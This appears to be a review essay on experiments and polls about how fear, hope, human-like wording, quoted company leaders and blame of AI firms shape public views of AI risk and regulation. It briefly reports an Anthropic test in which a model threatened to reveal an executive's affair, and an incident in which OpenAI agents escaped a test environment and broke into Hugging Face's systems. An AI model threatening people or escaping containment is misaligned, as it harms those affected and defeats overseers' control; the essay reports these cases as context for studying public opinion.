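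Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). The fear article raised their ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Only a third as many people chose "extremely low" after reading the fear article as in the control group, and 9% chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The fear article had the largest effect even though readers found it less credible, which reduced that effect.

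The pattern changed when Johanna asked about policy. She described a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and all three articles increased support for it. Average support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

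She also asked whether participants intended to look for more information about AI risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased these intentions compared with the control group. Readers who felt strong fear or hope were more likely to say they would do these things.

The hope article seems to have raised support for regulation mainly by making regulation look effective. Readers who felt more fear also supported regulation more, and those who felt more hope supported a pause less. One plausible explanation is that news of progress on safety makes an agency look worthwhile and a pause look unnecessary. But Johanna randomised the articles, not the feelings or beliefs they produced. Someone who already distrusted AI might feel more fear and want more regulation, whatever she read. The same problem affects *Governing Artificial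 Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey in which people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it.

The most informative comparison for Witte's model is between the fear article and the mixed one, because the mixed article kept some of the threat and added a response. The model predicts that the mixed article will produce more support for action. It didn't clearly produce more support for regulation, and it produced less support for the pause than the fear article did. If the groups were equal in size, however, each had about 300 people, so the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 4σ/√300, or 0.23 standard deviations. The efficacy statements in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data made a difference of about that size.

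The study also used only one article for each tone, so the results could reflect some other difference between the texts. For example, the hope article included facts about safety work that the fear article did not. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

### Describing AI in human terms

Single words also affect tone. Writers use *anthropomorphic* language when they say that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", rather than that a company uses it to produce an output. Critics argue that anthropomorphic language exaggerates what AI can do and feeds both hype and fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with US participants who had no background in computer science.

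Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven to eight pages of excerpts from three articles. The excerpts described either large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or recommendation systems, which choose the products and videos people see online. Each set of excerpts came in two versions with the same content but different wording, one human-like and one plain. For example, in the human-like version of one passage, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

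A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet on the dangers of AI, which Hou and colleagues included to check that a single reading could change opinions at all. The packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated tests in which its model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. After they removed people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained.

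The table shows the average change in three of the 13 outcomes, each on a five-point scale.

| Packet | Readers | Belief that AI is good for society | Confidence in safety testing | Belief that humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
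| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with *Bayes factors*, which here compare how likely the data are if wording has no effect with how likely they are if it has one. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes passed the threshold of 3 in favour of no effect, which means the data were more than three times as likely if wording has no effect. The other outcome was inconclusive. The calculation assumed that a meaningful effect would be about one-eighth of the scale, so effects much smaller than that remain possible.

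Plain wording did not clearly reduce the belief that humans may lose control of AI, though the FrameWorks Institute advises describing AI as a computer process to calm existential fears. For language models the belief fell, as the institute would expect, but too little to be conclusive. The plain packets, however, relied only on phrasing. They avoided human-like verbs and presented AI as a tool that people use, whereas the institute recommends telling people outright that AI has no awareness.

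### What one reading of the Doomsday packet changed

After reading the Doomsday packet, people thought AI was worse for society than they had before and had less confidence that tests could make it safe. Both changes remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes. The paper compares these readers only with their own earlier answers, as in the Existential Risk Observatory study, but readers of the other packets can serve as a rough control group. They became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, and the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point lower than they did on both measures.

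The same comparison changes the result for loss of control. Hou and colleagues call it inconclusive because the Doomsday readers' agreement fell slightly. But the statements after the reading were more extreme than those before it, and included the claim that humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell about 0.2 points less among the Doomsday readers than among readers of the language model packets, and 0.6 points less than among readers of the recommendation system packets. The warning therefore probably increased concern about losing control. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because the reading test removed 3% of the Doomsday readers and between about 5% and 19% of the others.

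The Doomsday packet did not noticeably change how much responsibility people gave to developers for harm, or whether they expected AI to replace human workers. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that warnings about one danger don't simply strengthen or weaken beliefs about others. But readers used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, falls within the range they class as inconclusive.

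A session that took 38 minutes on average changed people's overall opinion of AI by about a tenth of the scale. The experiment can't show how long the change lasted, because participants answered immediately after reading. It also doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the Doomsday packet differed from the others in its facts and sources as well as its tone. Two of its three articles featured warnings from people or companies that had built AI, which may have made them more persuasive.

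### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate researchers have tested frightening messages on a much larger scale and measured several outcomes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 treatments or to a control group that read a literary passage. One treatment was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. Participants then reported their belief in climate change, their support for nine policies and their willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task that involved picking out certain numbers, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

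The gloomy text increased willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other treatment. It reduced the number of trees that people earned, but did not reduce average support for climate policies. It seems to have lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and 65 on a 100-point scale, though this result is less certain than the others because Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated initial belief with a statistical model.

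The effect on tree planting may have little to do with emotion. The treatments that reduced it also took the longest, and people who had already spent more time on the survey may have been less willing to spend more on the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five treatments increased tree planting. The gloomy text did not, so time may not fully explain the effect.

*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* later compared eight emotions before and after reading among the 5,167 people who read the gloomy text. Anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt all rose, and higher levels of these emotions were associated with more belief, policy support, sharing and tree planting. Indifference was associated with worse outcomes more than helplessness was. This analysis used the same participants, so it isn't a replication, but it doesn't contradict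 the original result either. The text could reduce tree planting on average while the readers it upset most, who may have cared most about the climate to begin with, still planted more than the rest.

### Whether fear paralyses people

Frightening or gloomy messages made people more willing to engage with the subject in both experiments that measured this. Johanna's fear article increased intentions to learn about AI risk and discuss it, and the gloomy climate text increased sharing. These are only intentions, and sharing a post takes little effort, but they should be the first things to decline if fear makes people avoid a subject.

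The evidence on harder tasks is less clear. The tree-planting result is the main evidence for the objection, but the time people had already spent on the survey may explain much of it. Against the objection, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals changed behaviour as well as attitudes, at least when they made the risk personal. Neither AI experiment asked participants to do anything that took effort, so the question remains open for AI.

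Frightening messages may also fail with people who don't yet believe in the danger. The gloomy climate text seems to have reduced policy support in that group. Johanna's fear article sharply cut the share of people who considered the risk extremely low, which suggests that doubters about AI are easier to reach. But that result concerns perceived risk rather than policy support. Opinions about climate change are also older and, in many countries, more closely tied to political parties.

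A warning can weaken faith in the proposed solution, which is a more specific problem for AI campaigns than paralysis. The Doomsday readers became less confident that testing could make AI safe. In Witte's terms, the packet made the threat look greater and the response look less effective. A campaign for mandatory safety tests could therefore frighten people into doubting the law it supports. Some might move towards stricter measures instead, as Johanna's readers did when the fear article increased support for a pause. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, so their data can't show whether the Doomsday readers wanted stronger rules or had given up on rules.

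## Company leaders quoted as witnesses to the danger

Campaigners and politicians often support warnings about AI by quoting the people who build it. US Senator Bernie Sanders, arguing for federal intervention, wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future (Common Dreams, 2026). A company leader quoted this way is a *witness*, someone whose warning counts as evidence of danger. Members of the public make the same argument. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey respondent's comment that AI was a mistake and that "the creators of it have said so themselves". Most leaders have said only that AI is dangerous and that they intend to keep building it carefully.

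### Why a warning against the speaker's interest persuades

Listeners try to work out why someone is making a claim. If a car maker says its brakes are safe, its wish to sell cars explains the statement, whether or not it is true. If the company says its brakes are faulty, the wish to sell cars doesn't explain the statement, and the most likely reason left is that the brakes are faulty.

In a 1966 study by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, students read an argument about the powers of the courts that supposedly came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. A speaker therefore doesn't need a good reputation to be persuasive, as long as the audience thinks the statement goes against his interest.

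Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) later distinguished an audience's suspicion that a speaker is hiding what he thinks (*reporting bias*) from its suspicion that he is sincere but has a one-sided view of the subject (*knowledge bias*). A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest removes much of the first suspicion but not the second, so AI leaders can still be suspected of knowledge bias. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes industry insiders who work with unreleased models all week and spend their evenings with fellow enthusiasts, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Such people may sincerely overestimate what their systems will do.

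Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change a listener's mind:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

The fraction is the probability that the leader would issue a warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability that he would issue one if it isn't. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. She believes a leader would speak out with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it weren't, since a false alarm would only hurt his sales. The fraction is 8, so her odds rise to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. If she instead thinks warnings help sell AI, she might put the second probability at 0.3. The fraction would then be 1.33, and her estimate would rise from 10% to only 13%.

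These invented numbers show how suspicion about the speaker's motives can remove most of a warning's effect without reversing it. The warning still raises her concern as long as she thinks leaders are more likely to speak out when the danger is real than when it isn't.

### When a warning sounds like a boast

Calling a product too dangerous to release also implies that it is very powerful. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, accused it of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He compared the announcement to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing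 with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out that Altman was criticising a competitor and that his own company soon restricted access to a new security tool too.

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that when company leaders describe AI as immensely powerful and dangerous, they support the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. The article also allows that the leaders may simply be honest. Showing that a leader profits from a warning doesn't prove that he is insincere.

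Critics also accuse the leaders of hypocrisy, asking why they are racing to build something they call dangerous. This charge has a less certain effect on belief in the danger. Listeners may decide that the leaders don't mean their warnings, and discount them. They may also decide that the leaders are sincere but reckless, and blame them while still treating the warnings as evidence of danger.

Most Americans don't seem to see the warnings as marketing. In a Public First poll for Politico of 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September 2026, about half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

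In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) concludes from these results that the public largely believes what AI leaders are saying. The poll supports a narrower conclusion, because people can think a leader is sincere but wrong, and they can fear AI because of films or news stories without having heard a leader's warning. Even if people who consider the leaders sincere also see more risk, their fear may have come first and made the warnings sound more sincere.

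People may distrust AI company leaders and still find their warnings convincing. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders, although nearly as many were concerned about human survival. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that 70% of adults aged 18 to 34 in a CNBC poll did not trust Elon Musk to act responsibly on AI, and 69% did not trust Altman. These questions were about general trust or the leaders' conduct, not about whether their warnings were true. Like the criminal in the 1966 experiment, a distrusted leader could still be convincing, but only to people who think the warning goes against his interests.

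### Dial tests with leaders' warnings and a real incident

The most direct evidence on quoting company leaders about the dangers of AI comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July 2026, then revised its script and held a second round on 13 and 20 August. It hypothesized that a message should start with problems people already worry about, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks, and then call for regulation.

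In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

The second script replaced the three leaders with an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agents had escaped the isolated environment of a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering. The firm recommends the following order for messages to both liberals and conservatives:

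1. current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy
2. the Hugging Face incident, as an example of an emerging problem
3. future catastrophes, in which people use AI to cause harm or gain control over others, or AI itself threatens humanity
4. government measures to reduce these risks

An incident might persuade people who reject a leader's prediction because it has already happened, so they don't have to trust a forecast. A break-in at another company is also harder to dismiss as advertising, and it provides some of the precedent that warnings about extinction usually lack. But the incident showed that AI agents could escape a test and attack a company, which is far from showing that AI could end humanity. The story may make the larger danger easier to imagine without providing much evidence of how likely it is.

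The dial tests can't show that the incident caused the improvement. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts or say how many took part. It also made other changes between the rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have answered an objection before anyone raised it. Some participants then compared the incident to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The firm also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was happening to them, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. Other AI news between the rounds may also have changed people's views.

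The difference between liberals and conservatives is especially uncertain. Testing it properly would require four groups, with liberals and conservatives each split into those who read the leaders' warnings and those who don't. The test would compare two effects, each with its own chance variation, so the required number of people per group doubles from 16σ²/δ² to 32σ²/δ². With a standard deviation (σ) of 25 points, reliably detecting an effect 5 points larger (δ) among liberals would take 800 people per group, or 3,200 in all.

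Conservatives' doubts about the first script probably didn't come from a firm belief that AI is safe. In the September poll for Politico, 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The conservatives who doubted the script may have distrusted these particular leaders or wanted better evidence than a prediction.

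Policy support did not depend on winning this argument. Even in the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures were:

- testing of AI systems by the US Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of dangerous incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
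- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. Several conservative men worried that China would not follow rules that bound the US, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners may therefore need a witness or an incident to raise concern about catastrophe, but not to win agreement with basic safety measures.

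The firm also tested a script in which imagined opponents promised that AI would greatly improve health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims. This fits the idea that people discount self-serving statements, but participants may simply have found the promises exaggerated.

### Experiments that vary the source

A better test would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary the name attached to it. No experiment on AI appears to have done this with a company leader. The closest is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could reduce energy use in buildings, and two warned that AI could use as much electricity as entire countries. One text of each kind cited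 scientific work and the other cited a news article.

The text's content strongly affected beliefs about AI and the environment, while the source it cited made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. The positive text raised them by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The negative texts together also lowered ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points, although they mentioned only energy and emissions.

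Only one of the many outcomes differed significantly by source. The positive text increased preference for an AI-enabled fridge over a traditional one by 9 points more when it cited scientists (p = 0.036). With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues write in their discussion that the messenger "generally did impact" the effect of the messages, but they probably meant "did not", which would match their results and abstract.

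The experiment was less informative about policy support. The negative texts increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on average, and by 7.6 when they cited a scientist. The published p-value for the second figure (0.009, one-sided) implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the groups were similar in size, the study could reliably detect a difference between sources only if it was at least about 9 points (2.8 × 3.2). The source could therefore have had as large an effect as the message and gone undetected.

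The result is also weak evidence about statements against interest. The texts varied the apparent expertise behind a claim but not what the speaker would gain from it, since neither an unnamed scientist nor a news article has an obvious stake in AI. They also differed only in a few words and the link to the source. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on heating choices by Hafner, Elmes and Read, in which four types of messenger made no difference but the content did. The source may matter more for predictions about superintelligent AI, because readers can't check them and have to rely on the judgement of whoever makes them.

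*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports another experiment, in which AI experts read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. The passages differed in both author and argument, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

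Toscano and Stone instead removed the names from quotations by five public figures. Among US voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI builders should cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people, and 38% with Altman that AI will bring enormous gains through scientific progress. These percentages measure agreement with the statements alone, so they don't show how naming the speakers would have affected it. Altman's quotation also promised benefits rather than warning of danger. Repeating the survey with the names shown to half the respondents would measure the effect of each name, but testing company leaders as witnesses to the danger would also require quotations in which they warn of it.

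### Whether leaders' warnings made AI unpopular

Many people in the industry believe the leaders' warnings have frightened the public too much. White House AI adviser David Sacks said they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", Axios reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained that companies had made extreme predictions that had not come true, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI policy exec touts the benefits of AI*.

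Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, compares Anthropic with airlines, which learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminds passengers of crashes. She argues that Amodei's talk of safety similarly makes the whole AI industry seem unsafe. The comparison shows why a company might prefer to avoid the subject, but it isn't evidence that Amodei changed public opinion. The effect would be a problem only for someone trying to sell AI, and a campaigner who wants people to think about the danger would welcome it.

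Amodei denies that warnings are the cause. Gioino reports that Amodei thinks people dislike AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that he also described the problem as a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and technology that goes back decades. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since OpenAI's executives are criticising a rival's message and Amodei is defending his own.

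The claim that warnings frighten the public is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the public sees them as marketing, because a person who thinks a warning is only a boast has little reason to be frightened by it. The warnings could frighten some people and seem like marketing to others, but the size of each group in the Politico poll doesn't show how much the warnings changed anyone's view of AI.

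Poll trends can't show whether leaders' warnings raise public concern, because too much else changed at the same time. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* lists other possible causes, including job losses, pollution from data centres, scams and mental breakdowns linked to chatbots. Leaders could also be talking more about risks because the public and politicians are already worried. More capable systems could increase both the warnings and the worry, even if neither affected the other.

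The timing of changes in public trust also gives little support to the claim that warnings steadily reduce it. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, some from leading AI companies, signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose over the next two years, reaching 31% in 2025, before falling to 27% in 2026. The rise doesn't prove that the warnings were harmless, because trust might have risen faster without them.

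Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Axios cites a 2025 Stanford report in which over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. American leaders' warnings may have contributed to the gap, but the two countries also differ in their economies, media and people's past experience with technology companies.

An older version of the argument is about experts in general. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 2019 paper by Neri and Cozman, who argued that concern about existential risk may come more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. That was plausible when there were few incidents. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has become harder to separate the effects of warnings from those of incidents without an experiment.

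On 12 September 2026, Amodei went beyond warnings and called on the leading US AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. A call to slow one's own business appears to go against the speaker's interests more than a warning does, so it should be more convincing. But listeners may suspect that a leading company wants to keep its rivals from catching up.

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of this call. The Politico poll began the next day and found that 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue, but without answers to the same question from before the call, it is impossible to tell whether opinion changed. Landymore notes that an Anthropic researcher had also resigned the week before and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who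 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and the end of September. But a call to slow down could have made people more worried about catastrophe without affecting their answers to a question about everyday life.

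## Blaming companies and naming their leaders

Some campaigners quote company leaders as witnesses to the danger of AI, and others blame them for it. A *culprit* is a person, company or group blamed in a message. A message about lost jobs might blame Sam Altman, a class of people such as "billionaires", or OpenAI or the whole AI industry, much as the anti-tobacco "truth" campaign attacked cigarette companies. These versions can give the same facts about jobs but often direct readers to different remedies.

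### What the choice of culprit can change

In *A wise person plants a tree*, an interview study of how people in Poland cope with climate change, participants held politicians, corporations and the media responsible, but directed their disgust and rage mainly at the most powerful politicians. This suggests that people find it easier to be angry with someone they can picture, though interviews can't show that having a particular person in mind caused these feelings.

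*Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on blame, presents a model in which people assign responsibility partly by considering whether someone acted intentionally and why. People can more easily attribute intentions to one executive than to an industry, and AI leaders' own warnings show that they knew of the danger. But these leaders may also have reasons that reduce the blame, such as a belief that less careful companies would otherwise build the technology first.

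Blaming someone also implies that the harm is avoidable. *Scapegoating in Healthcare*, an essay on how health services respond to tragedies, argues that holding someone accountable gives society the "reassuring illusion" that tragedy is preventable. Harm from AI may really be preventable, because companies choose what to build. Blaming companies could therefore strengthen the belief that rules would work. In Witte's model, fear leads to action only if people hold a belief of this kind. Blaming one executive makes a weaker case that the harm can be prevented, since his rivals would carry on without him, and blaming billionaires in general may make the problem look too big to solve.

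Whom people blame can also affect which remedy they want. People who blame an executive may want him to resign or stand trial, while people who blame companies may want safety tests, legal liability or taxes. Blue Rose Research asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27% chose a tax on people with more than $50 million. The gap was wider among Trump voters (50% to 20%) than among Harris voters (47% to 33%). At least for job losses, a campaign that blames companies can therefore propose a more popular remedy than one that blames the rich, although neither tax would do much to prevent loss of control over AI.

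AI companies are already unpopular. In a Cook Political Report poll of 37 swing districts, voters viewed them unfavourably by two to one, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. In Blue Rose's March survey, 67% distrusted assurances from government and technology leaders that AI would not cause widespread job losses. Attacking the companies may therefore have less effect on how much people like them than on whom people hold responsible and what they want done.

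### Experiments on individuals and groups

People give more to help a specific victim than to help a "statistical" one. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) found a matching effect for punishment. People punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than equivalent unidentified ones, even when the identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. They also reported more anger at identified wrongdoers, and this anger statistically accounted for the harsher punishment.

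Later results are less consistent. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a plan for a new experiment, cites several studies in which being identifiable helped offenders and others in which it harmed them. Its hypothesis is that the effect depends on whether the person deciding the punishment was a victim or an observer. If so, naming an AI executive could affect an illustrator who has lost work to AI differently from a reader who has only heard about such cases.

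Research on inequality suggests that focusing on one person can make people more lenient. Walker, Tepper and Gilovich (2021) ran eight studies with 2,800 participants, according to the abstract in National Affairs' *Achievement Unlocked*. Participants considered an unequal distribution of resources fairer when they saw an individual at the top than when they saw a group. The researchers propose that people tend to think a rich individual has earned the wealth, so they support redistribution less. Another possible reason, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, is that people who dislike "the 1%" imagine especially bad members of it, so an actual member seems better by comparison.

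These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Small and Loewenstein compared an identified person with an unidentified one, and participants knew that both had done wrong. Walker and colleagues compared one rich person with several, and being rich isn't wrongdoing. An attack on an AI executive's fortune might therefore lead people to think about how he earned it, while an attack on his decision to release an unsafe product might make them want to punish him.

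For *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news reports about either individual cases or general conditions. Viewers more often held the poor responsible for poverty after reports about individual poor people, and society or the government responsible after reports about poverty in general. The size of the effect varied between topics. A story about one executive might likewise lead people to blame the executive's character and overlook the lack of regulation. The comparison is loose, however, because the individuals in the poverty reports were suffering from the problem, while the executive would appear as its cause.

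Blame can also meet a psychological need. In three studies of environmental damage and climate change, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012) found that people blamed a culprit such as oil companies more when they felt guilty about their own part in the damage, or when they felt a loss of control and its causes seemed unknown. Blaming the companies relieved guilt, which also made people less willing to act themselves. It restored some sense of control to those who felt they had lost it.

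Loss of control is probably the more common feeling about AI. In Blue Rose Research's deck, 57% of Americans feel unable to keep up with how quickly the world is changing. Naming a clear culprit could therefore make some people angrier but less anxious, so a survey question about worry might show no change or a decrease.

The table shows what each line of research predicts for a message that names an AI chief executive.

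| Research | Comparison | Prediction for naming an AI chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein | An identified wrongdoer or an unidentified one | More anger and more support for punishing him |
| Walker and colleagues | One rich person or a group | Less objection to his wealth than to that of "billionaires", and less support for redistribution |
| Iyengar | A single case or general conditions | More blame for him and less for weak regulation |
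| Rothschild and colleagues | Guilt or loss of control, with a culprit to blame | A stronger sense of control, or less guilt and less willingness to act |

None of these studies involved AI, and they can't show how much the results depend on which leader is named. Small and Loewenstein deliberately identified people in a way that conveyed no information about them, whereas the name "Elon Musk" conveys a great deal. Someone who admires Musk might excuse him for a decision they would condemn in an unnamed executive.

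### Blue Rose Research's advertisement tests

Blue Rose Research ran the largest set of tests that includes attacks on AI companies. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the firm tested more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts and influencers' clips. It estimated how much watching each video increased support for Democrats, then pooled the results to compare topics. Videos in a category it calls "AI-Specific Populism" increased support more than those on other topics.

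The deck includes an example script. It opens with the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and warns that "mega-corporations" will fire everyone and keep the profits. It then presents an "American Stability Plan", which promises:

- a new job for anyone who loses one to AI, with income protection up to $250,000
- healthcare without premiums
- protection from losing one's home, for people who are willing to work

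Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan. The script ends by accusing its opponents of lying and working "for the bots". It blames companies and billionaires as a group but names no one.

These tests measured support for Democrats, not concern about AI. The video might convince a viewer who was already worried about her job that Democrats have a plan, without making her more worried. It might also make a Republican much more worried without changing his vote. The result is useful to a Democratic campaign, but it doesn't show that blaming companies makes people more concerned about AI or more supportive of safety rules.

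Blue Rose's test also can't separate the effect of blame from the effects of everything else in the videos. The script combines a frightening forecast, a culprit and generous promises, and the promises alone could win votes. To find out what the attack on corporations adds, Blue Rose would need to test the same script without it. The videos on different topics may also have differed in quality or in when the firm tested them.

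With so many videos tested, the best results are also partly luck. If all 1,000 videos truly raised support by 1 point and each estimate had a standard error of 1.5 points, the largest chance error would typically be about 3.2 standard errors, or 4.8 points. The top video would then appear to raise support by almost 6 points. The average for a topic with 40 independently tested videos would have a standard error of only 1.5/√40, or about 0.24 points, so Blue Rose's conclusion about topics is safer than any conclusion about one successful script.

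Other researchers can't easily check the result, because the deck's text doesn't give the average effect for any topic and Blue Rose reveals little about its methods. Eschaton's *The Message Factory* (2025) quotes press reporting that the firm's findings are typically based on randomised trials, but that it doesn't share its methodology and that critics question who takes part in its web panels.

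### ITIF's critique

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, attacked the deck in *Polling as Propaganda*. ITIF calls the survey a Democratic messaging document and objects to its questions, its selection of results and the job-loss figure in the script.

The criticism that the questions are leading is partly right. In one question, people had to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and encouraging innovation, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Only 20% chose innovation, and 58% chose helping workers. ITIF objects that the question assumes that workers and companies are in conflict, although new technology can make both better off. The answers show which side people take when they have to choose, but not whether they think the choice is necessary.

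ITIF also claims that the survey primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy before measuring their views, but the deck doesn't support this. The question on whether "things in America are rigged for the elite", with which 64% agreed, was in a December 2025 survey, and the question about workers and profits was in a separate survey in March 2026. Most of the language ITIF objects to is Blue Rose's commentary on the slides, which respondents presumably didn't see.

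The strongest objection is to the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says this figure has no credible basis and that mainstream economic estimates are far lower. The script cites no source for the figure.

ITIF calls the deck "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda." It argues that living costs can't fall without higher productivity, and that technology must therefore eliminate some jobs. It would rather discuss how governments help displaced workers find new jobs, a subject on which it has its own policy agenda. But it accepts that economic insecurity is real and that worries about job losses deserve attention.

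The leading questions elsewhere in the deck don't affect the advertisement result, because the video tests are separate experiments with a different outcome. The false forecast matters more, because even if an experiment accurately measures the effect of a false claim, that effect may disappear when an honest campaign uses a realistic estimate instead. In a real election, opponents would also challenge the figure. But the script is only one example, and the comparison covers more than 1,000 videos, so the objection doesn't show that AI populism works only when it exaggerates.

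### Other tests of populist messages

A poll for Way to Win, a Democratic donor network, suggests a different conclusion from Blue Rose's tests. Salon's *Centrism is losing popularity, new data shows. Will Democrats listen?* (2026) reports that the poll asked 1,282 likely voters in six southern and south-western states to choose between populist and conventional messages on six topics. The pollsters compared answers in four groups that Democrats hope to win, such as independents and people who dislike both parties. The populist message won 16 of the 24 comparisons, one for each topic in each group.

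On AI, however, most of the groups preferred the conventional message, which promised cooperation with the technology industry to protect consumers without slowing the US in its race with China. Only Democrats with little motivation to vote preferred the populist message, which called for strong federal regulation so that AI would benefit everyone, "not just tech billionaires who own AI companies".

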